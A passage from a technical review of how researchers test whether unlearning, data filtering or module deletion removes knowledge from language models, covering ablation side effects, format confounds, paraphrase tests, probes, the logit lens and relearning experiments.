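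Deleting a neuron like this would raise the loss on technical terms without removing any facts about them. If the deletion adds 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit, the logit of a word 10,000 times rarer than its competitor falls by 0.92 relative to the competitor's. The size of the shift depends on how active the neuron was, so a fixed logit bias could correct only the average shift. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) used the same ablation method on Pythia and GPT-2 models and found last-layer neurons that disproportionately affect the loss on rare tokens.

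Two other follow-ups limit what entropy neurons can explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models largely share the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain the change in confidence after post-training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating entropy neurons changes whether a model answers from stored knowledge or from the prompt, more than ablating random neurons does, so removing them can change a model's answers as well as its confidence.

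### Training a network to work without its modules

A developer can make deletion less disruptive by training the network with the removable parts absent. Shilov and colleagues do this for text labelled as "retain". Roland and colleagues do it with their removable subject modules, in a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Every layer has a large core feed-forward block that always runs, in addition to the modules. The label on each batch of training text determines which modules run and which weights change.

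| Training batch | Parts that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most batches | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability $p_{cr}$ | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| A sensitive subject | Core and the subject's module | The module always, the core with probability $p_{as}$ |

Here "core" includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention heads and token embeddings. In the 800-million-parameter experiments, $p_{cr}$ was 0.2 and $p_{as}$ was 0.5. Each module had 49 million parameters, and each subject had about 40 million tokens of text.

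With these settings, the core processes 80% of general batches without any module, so it is often trained with zero in place of a module's output. A test on children's stories varied $p_{cr}$ and measured performance on general stories by compute ratio. With $p_{cr}$ at 0, the core alone scored 0.98, but adding a module lowered the score to 0.87 because the modules had never run on general stories. At values from 0.4 to 0.8, both configurations scored about 0.93. With $p_{cr}$ at 1, which meant a module was always present in training, the core alone scored 0.79.

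The last result demonstrates deletion shock. The general stories excluded the topics assigned to the modules, so the drop to 0.79 can't come from losing those topics. The core had come to depend on having some module present. Over the same range of settings, the compute ratio on removed topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71, but shock could explain part of this apparent improvement in removal. The ratio after brief fine-tuning also fell, from 0.90 to 0.83, so the change isn't just suppression that a little training reverses.

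Training on general text doesn't protect predictions about the removed subject in the same way. The virology module always runs on virology papers, and the core learns from half of those batches too. The core can therefore learn to predict virology text in a way that depends on the module's output. After the module is deleted, the core processes virology text without that output for the first time. A filtered model never depended on the module, so the model with the module deleted could have a higher loss even if it contained slightly more knowledge of virology.

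Setting $p_{as}$ to zero would prevent the core from learning from the sensitive text. In the stories experiment, however, this reduced the compute ratio on retained topics to 0.88, compared with 1.04 when the core always learned from them.

Roland and colleagues also multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number rose, performance on the module's subject improved steadily, reaching a compute ratio of about 0.98 for virology, while performance on general text stayed flat. Training never used intermediate values, so the smooth improvement is some evidence against a severe breakdown. It doesn't rule out a misleading constant offset, because the effect of an offset would also shrink gradually as the number rose.

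The method has an advantage when labels are incomplete. With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues ran and updated every module on the unlabelled text. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that let the unlabelled text through. The ratio on general text was still 0.96, so general disruption from deletion can't explain the difference. Training on the unlabelled text probably updated mainly the module for that text's subject, as in selective gradient masking.

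Optimal ablation could measure the remaining shock by replacing the virology module's output in each layer of the 800-million-parameter model with a fitted constant instead of zero. This requires 38,400 values (1,600 for each of 24 layers), fewer than the 50,257 biases that Shilov and colleagues fitted. A filtered model would need constants fitted in the same places on the same text. If the loss then fell much further in the model with the deleted module than in the filtered model, the zeros themselves had caused part of the original rise.

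### Losses on individual tokens

Average loss also doesn't show which tokens became harder to predict. To check whether a few tokens with extreme losses caused the high average, Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses of individual tokens in the biology test articles for the ablated model, the two filtered models and an unfiltered one. The ablated model had more tokens with moderately high losses and no large group with extreme ones. They interpret this to mean that the model lost biology knowledge broadly.

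A few tokens can dominate an average loss. After Baroni and colleagues removed the normalization layers from GPT-2 XL, its average loss on The Pile, a large mixed text collection, was 130.2 nats, compared with 2.44 for the original model. But the median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09 nats, and at least 99.9% of the losses were below 49 nats, so the remaining tokens must have averaged more than 100,000 nats. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences.

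However, Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses after fitting their logit biases, which are meant to reduce extreme losses on suppressed tokens. The plot may therefore lack outliers partly because of this correction. Without a plot of the uncorrected losses, we can't tell whether ablation produced any outliers.

Roland and colleagues instead examined one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, shading every token by how much higher its loss was than under the model trained on everything. Deleting the relevant module raised the loss mainly on specialised words, such as "latency" and "viral" in the virology sentence or "fission" in the nuclear one, and barely changed it on grammatical words. Restoring the module brought the loss on the specialised words nearly back to its original level. Roland and colleagues selected the sentences to illustrate the effect, so these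 examples don't show how common the pattern is.

The same change could produce both findings, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in an article are technical terms, and deletion raises the loss on each from 3 to 5 nats without changing the loss on other tokens. The average then rises by 0.4 nats. A plot of all the losses shows many tokens moving into the upper middle of the range, with no extreme outliers. If the tokens in one sentence are shaded by loss, the rise appears on a few technical terms.

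A model that never learned virology should have more trouble with the field's technical terms than with ordinary grammar, and the filtered model in Roland and colleagues' comparison shows this pattern. But so does a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes predictions as uncertain as possible on the text to be forgotten. Fine-tuning mostly reverses the effect of MaxEnt, so much of the knowledge was probably still there. A rise in loss confined to technical terms could therefore result from either removal or suppression.

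A rise in loss across many kinds of token is also ambiguous. The model may have lost knowledge used throughout the subject, but overconfidence or disrupted internal states can have the same effect. Very high losses don't prove suppression either, since a filtered model can give very low probabilities to words that were never training targets.

The loss on every correct token can even be exactly the same in both cases. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.40 to "RNA", the correct token, and 0.10 to "protein", a plausible alternative.

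| Model | "RNA" | "protein" | Loss on "RNA" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Vocabulary suppressed | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 3.00 |
| Distinction lost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The suppressed model still assigns "RNA" four times as much probability as the alternative, while the other model assigns the two about equal probability. A per-token analysis could detect this difference by comparing the correct technical term with plausible alternatives from the same field, both in the altered model and in a reference model that was never taught the material. If the altered model chose the correct term more often than the reference model, some of the knowledge would still be reaching its output.

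## Changes of format, style and wording

Loss can rise after a removal on some tokens that have little to do with the subject, such as those in the section headings and citations of a virology paper. Wording causes a similar problem, because a model can give a low probability to one sentence and a high probability to another that states the same fact.

### How layout adds to the loss

Filtering can prevent a model from learning a format. If the only scientific papers in the training data are about virology, filtering them out also removes every example of how papers cite sources or report results. Unlearning can damage a format the model has already learned, because gradient ascent raises the loss on every token of the forget text, including the headings and the reference list.

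The table compares three models on a virology paper, using invented losses in nats.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Trained on everything | Virology removed, other papers kept | All papers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings and citations | 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Technical terms | 10% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary prose | 70% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | | 1.90 | 2.14 | 2.47 |

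The last two models are equally bad at the technical terms, but the average loss rises by 0.24 nats for the first and 0.57 for the second. A researcher who had only the second model might attribute the whole 0.57 to missing virology, although 0.33 of it comes from the lack of papers of any kind.

### Keeping other papers in the training data

Roland and colleagues keep general papers in every model's training data to prevent this. In their 800-million-parameter experiments, these are 160 million tokens of arXiv papers on all kinds of subjects, as much text as the four removable subjects combined.

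The general papers match the format of some subjects better than others.

| Removable subject | Source | Is the source also in the general data? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | arXiv | Yes |
| Nuclear physics | arXiv and OSTI, the US Department of Energy's research repository | Partly |
| Virology | Europe PMC, an archive of life-science papers | No |
| Lisp code | The Stack, a code collection | Yes, but only other programming languages |

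Virology is therefore less well controlled than cybersecurity. Biomedical articles often have structured abstracts, ethics statements and accession numbers for gene sequences, all of which are rare on arXiv. A model trained without the Europe PMC papers would predict these badly too, so part of its higher loss on virology would come from the archive's conventions. The problem is different for Lisp, because the syntax that makes it look unfamiliar is also part of the capability.

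Researchers could estimate how much of the rise in loss comes from the archive's conventions by measuring loss on Europe PMC papers about another subject, such as heart disease. Suppose the filtered model's loss is 0.4 nats above the all-data model's on virology papers and 0.1 nats above it on heart disease papers. Roughly 0.1 of the 0.4 nats might then come from the conventions. Subtracting the full 0.1 could understate the lost virology, though, because virology papers also contain some biology that helps a model predict heart disease papers.

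The experiments on children's stories come closer to holding format constant, because all the stories come from one synthetic dataset and differ mainly in topic. Models trained without a topic had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on that topic and 0.96 on the topics they kept. A difference in topic alone can therefore produce a clear gap in loss.

Roland and colleagues also print sample continuations of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Only the content changed and the style stayed the same, although this is a single illustrative prompt.

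### Scoring only the subject's own words

Another control is to exclude layout and ordinary prose from the score. In the invented example, the loss on technical terms rises by 2 nats for both altered models, so the missing papers no longer affect the result. Rathi and Radford do something similar with their test articles. They discard documents on the wrong subject, then use the labelling method behind their training filter to remove individual tokens unrelated to the subject.

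Their token filter also lets the model learn how medical articles are organised, because it leaves the rest of each document in the training data. A filter that drops whole documents removes the format along with the facts.

Vocabulary suppression affects subject words most, so scoring only those words still requires a fitted logit bias or a comparison with plausible alternatives from the same field.

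A third option is to show the model the format in the prompt. A researcher could place part of a heart disease paper before the virology text and score only the virology. The example would show the headings and citation style but contain few facts about viruses. Every model in the comparison would need the same example, since it may help even a model that has already learned the format. Long examples would not fit in Roland and colleagues' models, which process at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

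### Forgetting the template but keeping the name

Unlearning can also change mainly the form of an answer and leave its content nearly intact. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* by making a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn ten invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. One question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer in the forget set repeats those details in 19 words before giving the three-word name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

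Yoon and colleagues measured the average loss separately on the repeated phrasing, which they call the template, and on the names:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}.$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Most of an answer's tokens belong to the template, so the answer's average loss can become very high while the loss on the name rises much less.

To test whether the model still had the names, they added the template to the prompt and let the model continue from the word "is". It gave the exact name in about 90% of cases, even at stages of unlearning when it rarely or never did so from the question alone. Tests of generated text can therefore miss a fact because the model never begins the sentence that would contain it. Loss is less prone to this problem if researchers score the name separately, because the model is always given the correct preceding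 words when the name's loss is computed.

Fine-tuning on the same format had a similar effect. After 23 steps on questions about the names of other authors, the model gave the forgotten names in 80% of cases. After the same number of steps on different questions about the forgotten authors, it gave none. These questions included the authors' names but not the template, so recovery depended more on the form of the question than on its subject.

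In a further experiment, the researchers applied gradient ascent to PubMed articles and then fine-tuned the model on passages that kept the sentence structure of one article but replaced its key terms with nonsense. One passage described caravans with a "basilican motif". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original article almost as well as before unlearning. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions and answers in the test's format restored much less of this ability. This is weaker evidence than the result on names because the nonsense passages kept some of the original words, such as the enzyme's abbreviation, and the test listed only five questions.

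*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) likewise finds that models tend to relearn from fewer examples when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data, even if the information is the same.

Yoon and colleagues propose to fix this by paraphrasing the forget questions before unlearning. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each question in a different form, then ran unlearning on the varied set. The loss ratio settled near 1. With the template in the prompt, the model gave the names in 30% of cases after 25 unlearning steps and in none at the later checkpoints. Varied wording makes the forget loss a better guide to whether the model has lost the name, although a model that no longer outputs a name may still contain it.

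The form of the question affects other methods too. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested models that had unlearned facts about 200 famous people. Training a model to refuse questions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on ordinary questions and by 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. For a single answer, those reductions would add 0.87 and 0.42 nats to the loss, so the same model would appear to have forgotten about twice as much when tested with ordinary questions. The reduction was smaller still on multiple-choice questions.

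### Probability moves to rephrasings

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so when unlearning makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. Many of the most likely alternatives may rephrase the same fact. Suppose a model answers a question with the following probabilities, and unlearning cuts the probability of the original sentence to 1% without changing the proportions among the other answers.

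| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Correct rephrasings | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The loss on the original sentence rises from 0.51 to 4.61 nats. But the chance of a correct answer falls only from 90% to 75%, because most of the lost probability moves to the rephrasings.

Gradient ascent can raise the probability of the rephrasings even more than this, because each step raises the logits of competing tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the most likely competing tokens begin a correct rephrasing, the training directly makes that rephrasing more likely.

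In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect. One of their examples is a TOFU question about which language an author usually writes in. The original model's answer is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After negative preference optimization, the benchmark's probability score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, yet the model's output was: "She mainly writes in English." A high loss on the original answer would have suggested that the fact had been removed from the model.

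To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original one-billion-parameter model and sorted them by probability. The most probable fifth were also the closest in meaning to the original answers, as rated by another language model. When the researchers tracked the sampled answers during unlearning, both gradient ascent and negative preference optimization at first made the most probable fifth more likely. Under gradient ascent, this effect later disappeared as the model broke down, and in one example the model only repeated the word "always". Under negative preference optimization, the rephrasings stayed probable, and the model's answers remained much closer in meaning to the originals than those of a model retrained without the forget set.

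The broken model and the rephrasing model both have a high loss on the original sentence, so we cannot distinguish them by that loss alone. A fixed logit bias would not help much with the rephrasing model either, because the original sentence and its rephrasings share many of the same words.

Li and colleagues' solution is to unlearn the model's own likely answers along with the original ones. When they did this, the probabilities of both groups fell throughout training. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) supports the need for something like this, finding that unlearning a single training example has minimal impact on similar examples, and that similar examples in the training data keep the method from fully removing the target's influence.

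### Testing held-out paraphrases

The clearest test is to measure loss on wordings that the unlearning method never used and compare it with the loss of a model that never learned the fact. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* does this with invented facts. In each setting, the researchers continued training an existing model on Wikipedia text mixed with four facts to forget and four to retain, each phrased in three ways. They repeated the training without the facts to forget to produce a matched retrained model.

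The retained facts make the test harder to pass. Without them, an unlearning method could pass the test by restoring the model from before the extra training. Here that would also erase the facts the model should keep, leaving a loss of 6.6 nats on them, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

The study covers nine models of 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. From these 45 model-seed combinations, the researchers produced 820 candidate unlearned models using several methods. A common way to judge such candidates is to check how closely their predictions match the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. Candidates that looked adequate by this standard averaged −2.82 nats on held-out paraphrases of the forget facts, relative to the level for facts the model had never learned.

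The minus sign means the loss was lower than for unlearned facts, so these models had residual knowledge. A difference of 2.82 nats corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. The candidates matched the retrained model on familiar wording but still predicted the supposedly forgotten facts when the wording changed.

To detect this without using the retrained model, the researchers built a screen from 16 invented facts that no model had been taught. For each fact, they calculated the difference between the candidate's loss on held-out paraphrases and that of the model before the extra training. They rejected a candidate if these differences were significantly lower for the forget facts than for the untaught ones. With four untaught facts, the screen could never have rejected a candidate. There are 70 ways to order four forget facts among four others, so the smallest possible p-value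 is 1/70, but the correction for testing up to 20 candidates requires 1/400. With 16 untaught facts, there are 4,845 orderings, so the p-value can be as low as 1/4,845.

The screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Rejection rates were 77–87% for methods that train on a loss over particular phrasings, such as gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and a method that trains the model to reproduce its earlier predictions on the forget facts. Methods that edited the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change that training on the forget facts had caused, generalised better across phrasings but damaged the retained facts more.

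Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization also pushed the loss on the forget facts far above the retrained model's, and the study measures forgetting on held-out paraphrases as well as the trained wording. These results can be consistent with the screen because it compares facts within the same model. Suppose the retrained model has a loss of 8 nats on the forget facts, and gradient ascent produces a model with a loss of 11 nats on those facts and 14 on equally difficult facts it never learned. Its loss on the forget facts is 3 nats above the retrained model's, but 3 nats below what the general damage would produce if the model had no knowledge of them.

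Small differences from a retrained model may be due to chance, because retraining gives varying results. The researchers retrained one setting in each of five model families three times and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the gap between runs was 0.93 nats for the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across families. The loss on a single fact could therefore differ by almost a nat between retraining runs. The 2.82-nat average is stronger evidence because it combines 948 measurements on individual facts, so chance variation tends to cancel out.

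Passing the screen does not prove forgetting either. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were within 0.93 nats of the level for untaught facts.

The untaught facts must also match the forget facts in style. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forget authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about them, compared with about 8 nats on newly written questions and answers, so the screen rejected every TOFU candidate. According to the study, the retained authors teach the model enough about the style of the answers to make the missing ones predictable, so the low loss was not evidence that the model knew the facts.

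In all 45 combinations on the invented facts, where the match was better, the screen rejected the model that still had the forget facts. It accepted the retrained model in 44. But outputs alone cannot prove removal, because subtracting 10 from the answer tokens' logits was enough for a model to pass the study's full set of output tests in 12 of the 45.

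## Probes, intermediate readouts and relearning

Researchers can't prove from output probabilities alone that a model has lost knowledge, so they also look inside it. They train linear probes to read facts from its activations and use the logit lens to turn middle-layer activations into token probabilities. They also fine-tune the model to see how fast a capability returns.

### Linear probes and control tasks

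A linear probe takes the activation vector $h$ at one position in a text and computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Researchers fit $A$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leave the model's weights unchanged. Suppose the prompt is "Maria Velden was born in the city of" and the label is the city. If the model has already retrieved the city by this layer, the activations for everyone born in Paris should share a direction. A probe trained on other people can then predict Maria's birthplace, even if later layers keep it out of the output.

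High accuracy can also come from the probe's own learning, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. In the real task, the probe identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

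| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network did slightly better than the linear probe on the real task, but it did almost as well on random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

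A low score is ambiguous too, because the fact may be at another layer, in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in weights that the prompt doesn't activate. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a stronger method, a small decoder trained to generate whole answers from the activations at each layer. Its results on three unlearning benchmarks indicate that current methods mostly leave the content in the activations and make the output insensitive to it. But the decoder trains on answers from the forget set, so some of its success could come from that training. Running the same decoder on a model that was never taught the content would show how much.

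### Probing models that never saw the data

A probe can score well above chance on a class that the model was never taught. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes a network trained on CIFAR-10 without one of the ten classes. A linear probe, trained on the network's frozen features with labelled images from all ten classes, recognised 45.1% of the images in the missing class, compared with about 10% for guessing. The features learned from the other classes evidently describe the missing one fairly well. A probe score of 45% on an unlearned network would therefore be no evidence of leftover knowledge. However, several of the unlearning methods tested left probe scores much higher than that while reducing the network's own accuracy on the class to zero.

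Rathi and Radford similarly found that, in language models trained on filtered text, linear probes could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. Probes on the filtered models did worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to separate the kinds of token they were trained on from the kinds they weren't. Recognising that a text is medical takes very little knowledge of medicine, so a probe for the subject is a poor test of whether a model knows the subject's facts.

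Even a model that was never taught a dangerous capability may have part of it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it mainly to a genome model, which is trained on genetic sequences instead of text. The model's developers had deliberately left out a large group of viral sequences. Simple linear probes could still find signals relevant to dual use in the model's activations, and in some cases fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge. The model may have learned these signals from the sequences that remained in its training data.

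### Reading middle layers through the output weights

Normally only the final layer's activations are turned into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same last step to the activations $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,$$

where $W_U$ contains the output weights and the result is a set of logits. If the correct answer has a high probability at layer 20 and almost none at the output, later layers have probably suppressed it.

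The lens doesn't show what the model uses internally. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that they may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

The formula also amounts to replacing the output of every later layer with zero, so it has the same problem as zero ablation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured one effect of this in GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. They averaged the logit lens's token probabilities over a large text sample and compared them with the averages at the model's real output. At most layers the KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits (about 2.8 to 3.5 nats), compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two ordinary models, one 75 times as large as the other. On two other models, the lens's top prediction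 was often the word the model had last read.

The tuned lens corrects this by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's own final output as closely as possible. Because the lens is never trained on correct answers, its training doesn't push it to learn facts the model lacks. But this makes it risky for detecting suppression, because if an answer is suppressed in the output, a lens fitted to that output can learn to suppress it too. Fitting the lens before unlearning and reusing it afterwards might avoid this problem, since Belrose and colleagues found that lenses usually transfer well from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

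Researchers sometimes treat a low logit-lens probability for the correct answer as proof of removal. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chemistry questions and then tried to remove the answers. They used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random direction, and changed only one layer. Accuracy on the English questions fell from 86% to 2% or less. The logit-lens probability of the correct answers in the middle layers fell from about 29% to 1.5%, which they interpret as genuine removal. But pushing the activations towards a random direction would probably make the lens reading meaningless whether or not other weights still held the answers, so relearning is a better test of whether the answers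 remain.

### How relearning tests work

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the altered model and measure how quickly the capability returns. If it returns much faster than a model that was never taught the capability can learn it, the altered model probably retained some of the knowledge. The test also resembles a real attack on an open model.

One relearning test measures how much forget text the model must train on to regain its original loss. Another fine-tunes the model on part of the forgotten material and tests it on the rest. A model can't work out where one invented person was born from learning that another was born in Rome, so if training on the second person's birthplace also brings back the first's, it probably reversed something that was suppressing both. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used the second test.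 When unlearning had left the model's other abilities intact, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge learned in pretraining, for every method tested.

### Testing the tests on known cases

Researchers usually apply these tests to models without knowing whether the knowledge is still present, so they can't tell when a test is wrong. For *Compared to What?*, Arsalan Kaleem built models where the answer was known. Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each one of 12 birth cities, all single tokens. The models would learn the cities of 108 people, then forget those of 48 and keep those of the other 60. No model learned about the remaining 48 people, who served as controls.

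The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 596 million. Kaleem made three kinds of reference model from each.

| Reference | How Kaleem made it | State of the 48 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Fine-tuned on all 108 people until it answered correctly | Known and given as answers |
| Never taught | Fine-tuned the original model on only the 60 retained people | Never learned |
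| Suppressed | Unlearned the 48 facts in the present model, changing only the top layers | Still in the lower layers |

Kaleem trained the suppressed models with negative preference optimization, freezing everything below the last layer or below roughly the last quarter of the layers. The frozen layers produce exactly the same activations as in the present model for any prompt, so they still contain whatever information about the cities they had before.

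Kaleem compared models at the first checkpoint where they answered no more than 15% of the forget questions correctly, kept at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on the retained people, and had at most 20% higher perplexity on general sentences. Each test gave every forgotten person a score. Kaleem compared these scores with the never-taught model's using AUROC, the probability that a random score from one model is higher than a random score from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the models.

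| Test | GPT-2, suppressed | Qwen3, suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to familiar questions | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to paraphrased questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

All three internal tests detected that the knowledge was still there, although the models' answers gave almost no sign of it. On most of the tests, models that had never been taught the knowledge and differed only in their random seed scored close to 0.5 against each other.

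Kaleem used the ordinary logit lens because it has no fitted component that could compensate for the suppression. Kaleem tested each probe only on people absent from its training data, so memorising names could not improve its score.

However, the suppressed models are fairly easy cases. The logit lens mostly read layers that unlearning had not changed, so their activations were certain to match the present model's. The last-layer probe is a harder test because unlearning had changed that layer.

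A measure Kaleem used in earlier, unpublished work failed the same check. It counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far on forget prompts as on control prompts. On GPT-2, this rule rejected an erasure method that had provably removed all linear information about the cities, and on Qwen3 it accepted one of the suppressed models.

### Probes and relearning disagree

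Kaleem then tested negative preference optimization and RMU without the frozen layers. RMU met the conditions for comparison only on Qwen3. A third method, gradient difference, never met them, because it couldn't remove the facts without raising perplexity too far.

| Model and method | Linear probes | Logit lens | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, negative preference optimization | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.69 |
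| Qwen3, negative preference optimization | 0.54–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Relearning suggests that the RMU model kept some information about the forgotten people that probes did not detect. Probes identified the right city for 10% of these people, the same as on the never-taught model. But after fine-tuning on half of them, accuracy on the other half rose much more than it did in the never-taught model. Kaleem subtracted the gain seen in a parallel run that trained on people no model had learned about, so practice at naming cities doesn't explain the result.

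The disagreement is clearest for RMU. For negative preference optimization on Qwen3, the relearning scores of 0.58 to 0.61 fall within the range of the probe scores. Kaleem also places each result on a scale from 0 for the never-taught model to 1 for the present model. On this scale, the same models score at most 0.11 on a probe at three-quarters depth and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable when its two ends are close together, and the comparison used only one never-taught model. These models also met the perplexity condition only after Kaleem relaxed it to 35%.

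Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights are still close to their values before unlearning. Suppose a layer stores a table of people and their cities, and unlearning disrupts the step that uses a person's name to find the right entry. The city would no longer appear in the activations, so a probe for it would perform at chance. But training on half of the people could repair that step for everyone. Chance-level probe accuracy therefore does not show that a fact has been removed.

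### Answers less likely than in a never-taught model

Kaleem also measured the log-probability of the correct city. In GPT-2, it averaged −9.0 nats for the never-taught model, or about one chance in 8,000. It averaged −28 and −46 nats for the two suppressed models, and −33 and −36 for the models unlearned without frozen layers. Even −28 nats is less than one chance in a trillion. In Qwen3, the average was −11.4 nats for the never-taught model and about −70 for the suppressed models.

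Missing knowledge can't easily explain such low values. A model that never learned where someone was born should not make the true city less likely than the other 11. Unlike technical terms that filtering has removed from the training data, the city names were still training targets, because the retained people were born in the same cities. An extreme loss on a forgotten answer is therefore a sign of suppression. It can also reveal the answer, if the true city stands out as the least likely of the 12.

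Part of the drop is general damage, which can be separated out using the 48 control people. The table shows how far, in nats, each kind of model fell below the never-taught model.

| Model | Drop for control people | Further drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 10–14 | 9–23 | 19–37 |
| GPT-2, negative preference optimization | 16–17 | 8–10 | 24–27 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 13–21 | 39–44 | 58–61 |
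| Qwen3, negative preference optimization | 10–15 | 13–32 | 23–46 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 | 8 |

General damage accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the second row. The further drop was statistically distinguishable from zero for every unlearned model, including those that showed nothing on the probes. Measuring it requires only output probabilities and a matched never-taught model.

Kaleem's models gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Kaleem describes this as the same gap that *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports, but that gap is in the opposite direction. Its loss on the facts was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which indicates leftover knowledge. Kaleem's result does agree with that study's finding that gradient ascent and negative preference optimization overshoot.

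### Relearning a whole subject

Researchers have also run relearning tests on whole subjects. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
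| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models needed well over half that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

This also helps answer the earlier question of whether selective gradient masking had removed biology knowledge or only suppressed it in biological contexts. If much of it had only been suppressed, the masked model should have relearned biology faster than the filtered models, and it didn't. However, the masked model was also slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model may learn everything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were equally weak on general text. In the later stages, the masked model's run converged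 with that of the less strictly filtered model. Its apparent advantage over that filter may therefore come partly from general weakness, but it still relearned biology far more slowly than the RMU model.

Roland and colleagues similarly report that deleting a module makes a capability about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as filtering the training data does, and substantially harder than unlearning it from a finished model does.

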